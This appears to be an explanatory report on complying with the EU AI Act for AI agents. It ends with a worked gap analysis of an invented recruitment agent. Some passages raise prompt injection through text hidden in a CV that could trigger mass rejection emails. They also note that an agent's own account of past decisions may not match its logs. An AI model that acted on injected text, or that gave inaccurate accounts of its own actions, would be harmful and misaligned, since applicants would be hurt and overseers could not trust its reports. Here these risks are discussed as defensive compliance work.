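| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Enterprise platforms | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |

The agents sold for business processes had the least safety information. The developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and only four agents had safety documentation about the agent itself rather than its model. Twenty agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Certificates were easier to find, since only five agents had no documented compliance standard.

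HubSpot's Breeze Agents, which business customers set up by filling in templates, illustrate the gap in supplier information. HubSpot disclosed a penetration test, a simulated attack on the software, but not its method or results. The agents need approval for actions by default, but those that start automatically can run without it. Staufer and colleagues call the finished agent a joint product of HubSpot and its customer. HubSpot can't anticipate every use, and its customers have no way to inspect how the underlying model behaves.

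The index measures what developers publish, so a missing test result doesn't mean the developer never ran the test. Developers may share more with paying customers, and Article 13 will require instructions for deployers, not for the public. The sample also excludes specialised products, which would rule out an agent built only for recruitment. Staufer and colleagues gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. A buyer who relies on public documents can therefore expect to find certificates but very little about how the agent behaves.

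### Responsibility spread over many companies

Better disclosure might not be enough. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents create a "many-hands problem", in which several companies shape each action but none has a complete view of the risk or full responsibility for it. The Act divides duties by role, on the assumption that each company can manage its risks using what its suppliers disclose. That information may arrive too late or lack detail, and a company with a legal duty may have no technical means of monitoring or overriding the agent. Tool makers are neither model providers nor system providers, so the Act mostly leaves their obligations to contracts.

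If an email service starts resending messages that appear to have failed, and the recruitment agent also resends them, an applicant could receive the same rejection four times. The email service, the vendor and the model company may each have documented their own product accurately, yet none of the documents describes how the products behave together.

Article 16 makes the vendor responsible for ensuring that the whole agent meets the Act's requirements, including the parts it bought. If the vendor can't get the information it needs to show this, it can't properly sign the declaration of conformity. This gives vendors a strong reason to demand information from suppliers, but a small vendor may have little power to obtain it. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all the agents relied on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so a vendor that dislikes one supplier's terms has few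 others to choose from.

Article 25(4) of the Act, which Gardhouse and colleagues cite as Article 24(4), requires technical access and other assistance as well as disclosure, and it applies to toolmakers that have no other role under the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the voluntary model terms the AI Office may publish for these contracts will produce enough cooperation. Their doubt is reasonable because model terms can't give a small vendor more bargaining power.

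Some of the best evidence comes from the vendor's own testing and doesn't depend on suppliers. A test with faulty tools should reveal the four rejections even if the supplier documents are incomplete. A limit of one message per applicant per day would prevent most of the harm even if nobody foresaw the cause.

The objection is strongest where the parties have no contract. If an applicant's own agent negotiates interview times with the company's agent, nobody can demand documentation from the applicant's supplier. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information companies already provide under the Act, which would help authorities see such patterns. EU-level work on agents is at an early stage. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Act's Advisory Forum discussed agents on 16 November as one possible subject for its future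 work.

In the meantime, each register line that relies on a supplier's statement should name the supplier and the firm's own check of that statement. A line with no such check should not score above 1.

### Notices and explanations

The Act gives the deployer separate duties towards its workers and towards the people it makes decisions about. Article 26(7) requires an employer to inform affected workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace. The duty applies if the staffing company's agent ranks current employees for an internal vacancy. Recruiters who only use the agent are probably not "subject to" it, but they are if it also assesses their work. National law may require consultation as well as notice.

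Article 26(11) requires deployers to inform people, including job applicants, that they are subject to an Annex III system that makes or helps make decisions about them. The duty therefore applies even if a recruiter makes the final decision. The paragraph does not specify the wording or timing, but it makes sense to inform applicants before they apply, when they can still ask for an alternative. A privacy notice that mentions "automated tools" is weak evidence that the deployer has informed applicants, because they could read it without realising that an agent will rank them.

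Article 86 gives some people a right to an explanation from the deployer. It covers decisions based on the output of an Annex III system, except in critical infrastructure, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. For a rejected applicant, it might read:

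"Our AI agent compared your CV with six requirements and found no forklift licence. It placed you 41st of 60 applicants. A recruiter read your CV and confirmed the rejection."

The company has to write this explanation from its logs, because the agent's own account of an old decision may not match what happened. An assessor who tests the logs on an old rejection can also ask for an explanation and check that log entries support every statement in it.

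The right under Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. The GDPR entitles people to information about the logic of significant decisions made solely by automated means. If a recruiter genuinely makes the decision, the GDPR rules may not apply, but Article 86 still can, because it covers decisions that people make based on the system's output.

Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act doesn't give people a right to sue. A rejected applicant can complain to the authority or sue under other laws, such as those against discrimination.

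### An email to someone who never chose to deal with the agent

Suppose an applicant names her former manager as a referee. The agent emails him under a recruiter's name, reads his reply and asks two more questions. He has not applied for anything or visited the company's website, and he thinks he is writing to a person.

| Duty | Applicant | Former manager |
|---|---|---|
| Notice about a high-risk system, Article 26(11) | Yes | No, because the decision is not about him |
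| Explanation, Article 86 | Yes, if the conditions are met | No |
| Disclosure of AI interaction, Article 50(1) | Yes, when the agent corresponds with her | Yes, on the most natural reading |
| Information about personal data, GDPR | Yes | Yes |

Article 50(1) is therefore the provision of the Act that matters most to him. It requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design those systems so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. An email signed by a recruiter does not make it obvious. The notice must be clear and must come no later than the first interaction. This duty already applies, and COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the European Commission has published guidelines on it.

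It is less clear whether a single email that invites no reply, such as a standard rejection, counts as direct interaction. Nannini and colleagues list Article 50 among the rules for sales agents that draft personal messages to potential customers. A notice takes one sentence, so the company has little reason to rely on a narrower reading.

The provider must design the notice. The deployer's duties in Article 50 cover other matters, such as emotion recognition, deepfakes and certain published texts, and don't extend to this private email. Staufer and colleagues found no documented default disclosure for 21 of the 30 agents, and enterprise platforms generally left disclosure to their customers. Their index predates August 2026, so some vendors may have changed this since. If the vendor provides only an optional setting, the staffing company should still switch it on and record a gap for the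 vendor.

The GDPR also protects the former manager. Because the company got his address from the applicant, it must generally tell him who is using his data and why, at the latest when it first writes to him. The first email could include a link to that information and a way to reach a recruiter. The assessor can check all this by giving their own address as the former manager's in an invented application and reading every message that arrives. The notice should still appear when the agent replies to an old conversation or a recruiter edits the text.

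### Who answers for personal data

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, gives detailed guidance on agents in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). The guidance treats an agent as a means of processing data, so the controller, here the staffing company, remains responsible when an agent does the work.

The AEPD suggests working out the other companies' roles by starting with the relationships that would exist if people did the same job without an agent, then adding any further processing the agent causes. The table applies this method to the recruitment agent.

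| Company | What it does | Likely role |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing company | Decides to screen applicants with an agent | Controller |
| Vendor | Hosts the agent for the staffing company | Processor, which acts on the controller's behalf |
| Model company | Receives CV text through the vendor | Sub-processor |
| Client | Receives a shortlist and decides whom to hire | Separate controller |
| Public holiday service | Receives a date and no personal data | None |

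A company's role can change if it uses the data for a purpose of its own, for example if the model company also trains its next model on the CVs. The AEPD accepts that such use may be lawful, but expects the controller to watch for it, document the data flows and identify each company's role. For processing with a serious impact on people, it wants evidence beyond contracts, such as tests and a study of incidents that other controllers have reported.

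The agent can also process personal data about people who were never part of the original task. The AEPD gives the example of emails and meeting minutes that mention other people. The former manager's answers could likewise be stored in the agent's memory and influence a later decision about him. The company must therefore set a deletion date for his details and be able to find them if he asks for a copy.

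The AEPD adds that a supervisor's responsibility can't replace the controller's care in designing the processing and choosing the agent. So a contract or staff policy that makes the recruiter responsible for "all outputs" doesn't make up for inadequate supplier checks.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how an Annex III system will affect people's rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies and private firms that provide public services, except when the system is for critical infrastructure. It also covers any deployer that uses a high-risk system to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices for their life or health insurance. A city council that uses an agent to screen applicants for its own jobs must do this assessment, and so must a bank whose agent scores borrowers. A private staffing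 company that fills ordinary vacancies normally does not have to.

The European Commission published a draft template for the assessment on 16 November 2026 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). The template turns the six elements of Article 27(1) into questions. The right-hand column below adds what a council should include for a recruitment agent.

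| Element | What to add for an agent |
|---|---|
| The deployer's processes that will use the system | Every action from reading a CV to sending an email |
| Period and frequency of use | Hours of operation and number of actions, including at night |
| Categories of people likely to be affected | Applicants, and others the agent contacts or reads about |
| Specific risks of harm to them | Harm from combinations of tools, using the vendor's instructions as a source |
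| Human oversight | Which actions wait for approval, and who can stop the agent |
| Measures if harm occurs, including governance and complaints | How to stop the agent, find everyone affected and reopen decisions |

Kumar recommends assessing the system's connections as well as the system itself. For example, before the council answers the question about affected people, someone should check whether the agent can search the whole mail server or only the recruitment inbox. Access to the whole server could expose every resident who has ever written to the council.

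The draft comes with an explanatory notice on who must do an assessment, when, and how it relates to the provider's duties. The public can comment until 15 January 2027. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it and send the results to the market surveillance authority, and the European Commission plans an online version. A council can start now, because the law already lists the six elements, even if the template's questions change. The council must update the assessment when an element changes, for instance when the agent gains a tool that reaches new people.

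#### Reusing a GDPR assessment

The amended wording on the *Article 27* reference page lets a deployer refer to the relevant sections of its GDPR assessment in its fundamental rights impact assessment, or copy them into it. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* combines both assessments in one form, which begins with a shared description of the data, the processing operations, the AI system and the parties involved.

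Those descriptions are the easiest parts to reuse, provided they are current. The AEPD doesn't consider a GDPR assessment compulsory for every agent, but says that a firm should review an existing one when an agent is added to the processing. An assessment from 2024 that says recruiters read the CVs would describe a process the council no longer uses. The council should update the GDPR assessment before referring to it.

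The parts on harm need more work, because a GDPR assessment may cover who can see an applicant's health data but not whether the agent gives disabled applicants too little time to answer its questions. Complaint arrangements and the frequency of use are often missing too. A private staffing company can also use the six elements to find people its GDPR assessment overlooked, such as the former manager.

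## A worked gap analysis of a recruitment agent

This section uses real laws and published cost estimates, but the company, its agent, its staff and its test results are invented.

### The company and its agent

Brennholt is a logistics company with 600 employees and an annual turnover of EUR 120 million. It receives about 6,000 job applications a year and rejects about 5,400. It holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its AI management system. Its engineers built a recruitment agent on a model they buy from a large AI company. The agent reads CVs, ranks candidates, books interviews and emails rejections. Two depots have been trying it on real applicants since September 2026, and Brennholt wants to use it across the company.

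Ranking applicants falls under point 4(a) of Annex III, and the agent profiles people, so no exception applies. Brennholt is both provider and deployer because it built the agent for its own recruiters. The engineering department therefore has to write instructions for use, even though the recruiters are colleagues.

Nannini and colleagues advise providers to decide early how many AI systems a product contains, since an agent that delegates to sub-agents could count as one system or several. Brennholt's agent passes bookings to a scheduling component. Nobody supplies that component separately, so the company assesses the whole product as one system.

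Brennholt could argue that the pilot already put the agent into service, so the high-risk rules would apply only after a significant design change. But it expects to replace the model about once a year, which could soon end the exemption. It therefore plans to comply from 2 December 2027.

Brennholt is a small mid-cap, which the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) defines as a company too large to be a small or medium-sized enterprise, with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to EUR 150 million or a balance sheet of up to EUR 129 million. This status lets it use the simplified documentation form and limits its fine for breaching most high-risk duties to 3% of turnover (EUR 3.6 million).

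### The 40 lines

An internal auditor who had no part in building the agent finishes the register on 4 December 2026. It has 40 lines, fewer than a complete register would have, because Brennholt has grouped related requirements for a first pass.

| Articles | Lines | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 Risk management | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 Data | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
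| 11 and 13 Documentation, instructions | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 12 and 19 Logs | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 14 Human oversight | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 17 and 25 Quality management, suppliers | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 26 Use | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 43 and 49 Conformity assessment, registration | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 Disclosure of AI | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
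| 72 and 73 Monitoring, incidents | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 14 | 6 | 3 | 17 |

Someone who read only the files would find a relevant document for every line graded 1 or higher, or 26 of the 40 (65%). Only the 17 lines at grade 3 (42.5%) also have proof that the control works on this agent.

The certificate helped most with data and logs, because the engineers already kept good records and the auditor could check them against the running agent. It helped least with incidents and the conformity assessment, where Brennholt had nothing that met the Act's requirements.

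### Ten lines in full

The table prints one line for each kind of gap described in the preceding sections.

| Duty | Evidence found | Grade | Gap | Fix | Owner | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action risks, 9(2): identify harm to applicants | Impact assessment of "a tool that scores CVs" | 1 | Leaves out emails, bookings and combinations of tools | Assess each tool and each pair of tools | Risk manager | 29 Jan 2027 |
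| Whole-task test, 9(8): test against thresholds set in advance | Test procedure; results for CV matching only (98% correct) | 1 | Nobody has tested a whole application from start to finish | Run 100 invented applications five times each | Lead engineer | 24 Sep 2027 |
| Memory, 15(4): limit feedback loops | Policy on training data only | 0 | Notes on managers' preferences can affect later rankings | Delete notes when a vacancy closes | Lead engineer | 31 Mar 2027 |
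| Attack resistance, 15(5) | Rule in the system prompt; agent shares a recruiter's login | 1 | Text hidden in a CV could trigger emails | Separate account with minimal rights; injection tests | Head of IT security | 30 Apr 2027 |
| Recruiter review, 14(4): notice and override bad rejections | Procedure, approval screen, 640 approvals | 1 | Recruiters have no time to read | Reserve review time; plant invented errors | Head of recruitment | 26 Feb 2027 |
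| Tracing, 12(2)(a): log events that reveal a risk | Detailed log; a colleague traced four of five rejections | 2 | The log lacks the job description's version | Record the version; repeat the test | Lead engineer | 29 Jan 2027 |
| Model changes, 17(1)(a): manage modifications | Release procedure in daily use | 2 | The supplier can update the model without it | Fix the model version; test each new one | Lead engineer | 30 Apr 2027 |
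| Incidents, 73: report on time | Plan for IT outages | 0 | No trigger for unfair rejections, no legal deadlines | Write a procedure and rehearse it | Compliance manager | 28 May 2027 |
| Model supplier, 25(4): written agreement | Standard terms of service | 0 | No promise of test access or notice of changes | Negotiate an agreement | Head of purchasing | 30 Apr 2027 |
| Disclosure, 50(1): tell applicants they are dealing with AI | None; emails carry a recruiter's name | 0 | Applicants think they are writing to a person | Add a notice to every message | Lead engineer | 11 Dec 2026 |

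### Two disputed grades

The head of recruitment wanted to score recruiter review 3 because all 640 rejections had a named approver. A colleague who had watched the recruiters wanted to score it 0 because nobody was reading the applications. The log supported the colleague's observation, since the median approval took five seconds and a proper check takes about three minutes.

The auditor chose 1 because the line is about whether recruiters notice bad rejections, and the records suggest they don't. A 0 would be wrong because a written procedure covers the duty. A 2 would be defensible, since the approval screen works and people use it every day. The choice between 1 and 2 doesn't affect the count of 17, but it does affect the remedy. With a 1, the company should first give the recruiters time, whereas with a 2 the next step would be to test them.

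The lead engineer disputed the grade of 2 for tracing. A colleague from finance had tried to reconstruct five old rejections from the log alone and succeeded with four. The engineer argued that this met the requirements for grade 3 because it was a dated test on the right agent, with steps and results. The test was strong evidence, but it showed that the log was incomplete, and grade 3 requires a control that someone has shown to work. The grade stays at 2 until the engineer adds the missing version number and someone repeats the test.

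### What to fix first

Brennholt can't honestly sign the declaration of conformity until the system meets every requirement. The order in which Brennholt closes the gaps still matters, because its engineers can't do everything at once and some gaps are already hurting people.

| Priority | Lines | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anything that blocks lawful use | Disclosure, model supplier, conformity assessment, registration | The law forbids use without them |
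| Harm that nobody can undo | Recruiter review, attack resistance, action risks, memory, incidents | An apology doesn't give an applicant the job |
| Missing proof | Whole-task test, tracing, model changes | The control may work, but nobody knows |
| Paperwork | Recruiters' user guide, which omits a new calendar function | The function works, and people know how to use it |

Telling applicants that they are dealing with an AI comes first because Article 50 already applies and the agent exchanges messages with them about interview times. Adding a sentence to those messages takes an afternoon. The conformity assessment has the same priority, although the company can finish it only at the end.

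Recruiter review also has legal consequences before 2027. Nannini and colleagues list Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions, among the rules that recruitment agents trigger. If recruiters approve rejections without reading them, an authority could regard those decisions as fully automated. Brennholt therefore reserves review time from 14 December and plants invented errors in the queue until late February.

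The Act gives some support for ranking irreversible harm above missing proof. Article 7(2), which Osborne Clarke reproduces, lists what the Commission must consider before it adds uses to Annex III. One factor is how easily an outcome can be corrected or reversed. Outcomes with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights don't count as easily reversible. The provision doesn't bind Brennholt, but it is a good reason not to treat a discriminatory rejection as minor just because a recruiter can reopen the file.

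### Why a multiplied risk score can mislead

Many firms rate each gap from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for severity, multiply the two ratings, and start with the highest-scoring gap. Brennholt's risk manager tried this on four gaps.

| Gap | Likelihood | Severity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No whole-task test | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Outdated user guide | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Hidden text in a CV triggers hundreds of rejections | 1 | 5 | 5 |
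| No disclosure to applicants | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The company would update a user guide before it dealt with mass rejections or a present breach of the law.

Multiplying is sound when the numbers are real quantities, such as a 2% chance of losing EUR 100,000, but these ratings are only ranks. A severity of 5 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily five times as bad as a 1. Suppose the risk manager kept the same judgements but numbered the severity levels 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100. The mass rejections would score 100, the missing test 40, the user guide 15 and the missing disclosure 5. Renumbering alone would move the most dangerous gap from joint last to first.

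Disclosure ranks last on either scale because a harm score doesn't account for whether something is illegal. The Act defines risk as the "combination" of the probability and severity of harm but doesn't require multiplying them. Brennholt sorts its gaps by the four priorities and uses the ratings only to order gaps with the same priority.

### Fixing the agent or narrowing it

Brennholt can either make it safer for the agent to send rejections or remove its permission to send them. If it removes the permission, the agent saves each rejection as a draft and a recruiter sends it. Interview invitations go out through the calendar with fixed wording, so the agent's account doesn't need permission to send email. Removing the permission changes four of the ten printed lines.

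| Line | Keep the right to send | Remove the right to send |
|---|---|---|
| Action risks | Assess every way a rejection email could go wrong | Most of these harms disappear |
| Whole-task test | Test up to the email, including attempts to send without approval | Test up to the draft, and try once to send directly from the account |
| Attack resistance | Build a hold outside the model, add an hourly limit and test both | Hidden text can't send email, though it can still affect the ranking |
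| Recruiter review | A recruiter reads, then approves | A recruiter reads, then sends |

Letting the agent send rejections itself saves little time. If a recruiter reads each application before rejecting it, sending the finished draft takes perhaps ten seconds more, or 15 hours a year for 5,400 rejections. Reading the applications takes 270 hours at three minutes each, and the company needs that review whether the agent or the recruiter sends the rejection. But removing the agent's permission to send doesn't prevent careless review, because a recruiter can press "send" as thoughtlessly as "approve".

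Article 9(5) also supports narrowing the agent's permissions, since it puts design measures first and removing a permission is feasible. A provider may still keep the permission and rely on a hold, but should record why the hold reduces the risk enough.

The other six printed lines stay as they are. The agent still ranks and profiles applicants, so it remains high-risk and the register still has 40 lines. If recruiters open only the top 20 applications, the ranking has in effect rejected everyone below them, even if no email is sent. To leave the high-risk class, Brennholt would have to remove the ranking and the profiling and keep, for example, a scheduler that only compares calendars. Recruiters would then have to sort all 6,000 applications themselves.

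On 9 December, Brennholt removes the agent's right to send and decides not to restore it. Nannini and colleagues expect the European standards to require that deployers can adjust which actions need a person's confirmation. The engineers lock sending off, because if a recruitment manager could switch it back on, they would have to test that setting too. Restoring the right after the conformity assessment would probably be a substantial modification unless the assessment had covered it.

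### Working back from 2 December 2027

Brennholt has 12 months. It plans from the end, so each row below has to be finished before the row above it can be.

| Latest date | Task | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 26 November 2027 | Sign the declaration, apply the CE marking, register the system | A conformity assessment with no open failures |
| 19 November | Finish the internal conformity assessment | Final test results and technical documentation |
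| 1 October | Decide whether to launch | Results from the version that would go live |
| 24 September | Finish the final tests and rehearse an incident | A frozen version |
| 30 July | Freeze the model, tools, instructions and permissions | All technical fixes, and a model version the supplier will keep available |
| 30 April | Sign the agreement with the model supplier | Talks that begin in December 2026 |
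| 29 January | Finish the assessment of action risks | The inventory of the agent's actions |

Risk assessment comes early because its results shape the access limits, the oversight and the tests. Nannini and colleagues place it near the start of their 12-step sequence for providers for the same reason. They also observe that most engineering teams lack expertise in fundamental rights. Brennholt's risk manager therefore hires a discrimination lawyer for a week in January. Without the lawyer, the engineers might list every technical failure but overlook a ranking that disadvantages people who have taken parental leave.

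The freeze keeps the test results valid. Brennholt allows eight weeks for the final tests, including one round of repairs. If a repair changes the ranking, the engineers have to repeat the affected tests, so a serious fault found in mid-September would probably use up the spare time.

The supplier agreement is the biggest risk to the schedule because Brennholt doesn't control it. If the supplier signs three months late, on 30 July, the freeze could slip to 29 October and the final tests to 24 December, after the duties begin to apply. The head of purchasing therefore asks a second supplier for terms in January. Changing the model would take some work in spring, but by September it would mean restarting the tests.

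The Commission's guidance on post-market monitoring may not appear until five weeks after the freeze, so the compliance manager writes the monitoring plan in June and leaves two weeks in September to adjust it.

#### The decision not to launch

The managing director, who isn't part of the project, will decide on 1 October whether to launch the agent. The company writes down the rules for that decision now, before anyone has spent another year on the agent. The company won't launch it if any line on irreversible harm is below grade 3, if the agent misses a threshold in the final tests, or if the supplier hasn't signed.

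If the answer is no, Brennholt also stops the pilot before 2 December. Continuing it in the hope of an exemption would contradict the company's own decision about the agent's safety. Recruiters would then have to screen every application by hand, which at ten minutes each would take 1,000 hours a year, or about 20 hours a week. Two months is enough time to find a part-time recruiter, which is the main reason for deciding in October.

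### What compliance may cost

Most published figures for the cost per system come from work the European Commission did before the Act existed. A summary table for its *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* gives these direct costs to businesses.

| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements, one-off | EUR 6,000–7,000 per application |
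| Meeting the requirements, recurrent | EUR 5,000–8,000 per application |
| Verifying compliance, one-off | EUR 3,000–7,500 per application |
| Auditing a quality management system | EUR 1,000–2,000 per day |

"Application" here means a use of AI, not a job application. The one-off costs total EUR 9,000 to EUR 14,500, excluding any audit of the quality management system.

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal to postpone the high-risk rules, still relies on the original impact assessment for its estimate that documentation and information cost about EUR 8,000 per system. It expects the simplified rules to save a small mid-cap about EUR 2,000 of that. It puts registration at EUR 100, based on two and a half hours of work at EUR 40 an hour.

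The Commission also estimates that compliance would cost 34% more without harmonised standards. In the survey behind this figure, 20% of respondents expected an increase of more than 80%, about 13% expected 50–80%, and about 27% expected 20–50%. The rest gave no figure. Averaging the responses using 80%, 65% and 35% for those groups and zero for everyone else gives exactly 34%, so the Commission seems to have counted missing answers as no increase. Excluding the missing answers would raise the average to about 57%.

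#### What the estimates leave out

The largest omission is the quality management system. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said they had not counted it because most companies that make AI already have one. CEPS, a think tank that worked on the Commission's supporting study, puts the cost of a new system at EUR 193,000–330,000, plus EUR 71,400 a year for upkeep, in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021). Only a company starting from nothing would pay all of that. Brennholt should pay less because it can extend its ISO/IEC 42001 system, but the published figures don't show how much less.

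The estimates also predate today's agents. At the Commission's rate of EUR 40 an hour, Brennholt's 270 hours of reading rejected applications would cost EUR 10,800 a year, more than the whole recurrent estimate. Repeating the tests for each new model, negotiating with the supplier and rehearsing incidents would add to that cost.

Some published figures are much higher. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites a German AI Association study that puts annual costs at EUR 300,000, including more than EUR 200,000 for certification. The association represents companies that would pay these costs, and a recruitment agent needs no outside certificate under the Act. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes an estimate of EUR 23,850–40,400 per system to the Commission but names no document, so the figure is a poor basis for a budget. A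 firm will get a better estimate by adding up the working days for each fix in its own register.

### A short test for a reviewer

A reviewer with half a day can randomly pick five of the lines graded 3 and ask their owners to repeat the tests. If four of Brennholt's 17 such grades were wrong, the sample would include at least one of them about 79% of the time. The reviewer can use the remaining time to look for the signs below.

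| What to check | Sign of a proper analysis | Sign of a poor one |
|---|---|---|
| A test behind a grade 3 | The owner repeats it and gets the same result | The owner opens a policy or an old screenshot |
| The version tested | It matches the agent now running | The model or a tool has changed since |
| An email the agent sent last week | The register covers what could have stopped it and who would have noticed a mistake | The register covers only the ranking |
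| The stop control | A recruiter uses it without help | The recruiter has to call an engineer |
| The sources of evidence | Most lines rest on their own records | One AI policy supports 20 lines |
| The grades | Some are low, and the file explains the disputed ones | Almost every line has the same grade |
| Owners and dates | Each gap has one named person and a deadline | "AI team", "ongoing" |
| The decision to launch | Someone outside the project can say no, under written rules | Nobody can say what would stop the launch |
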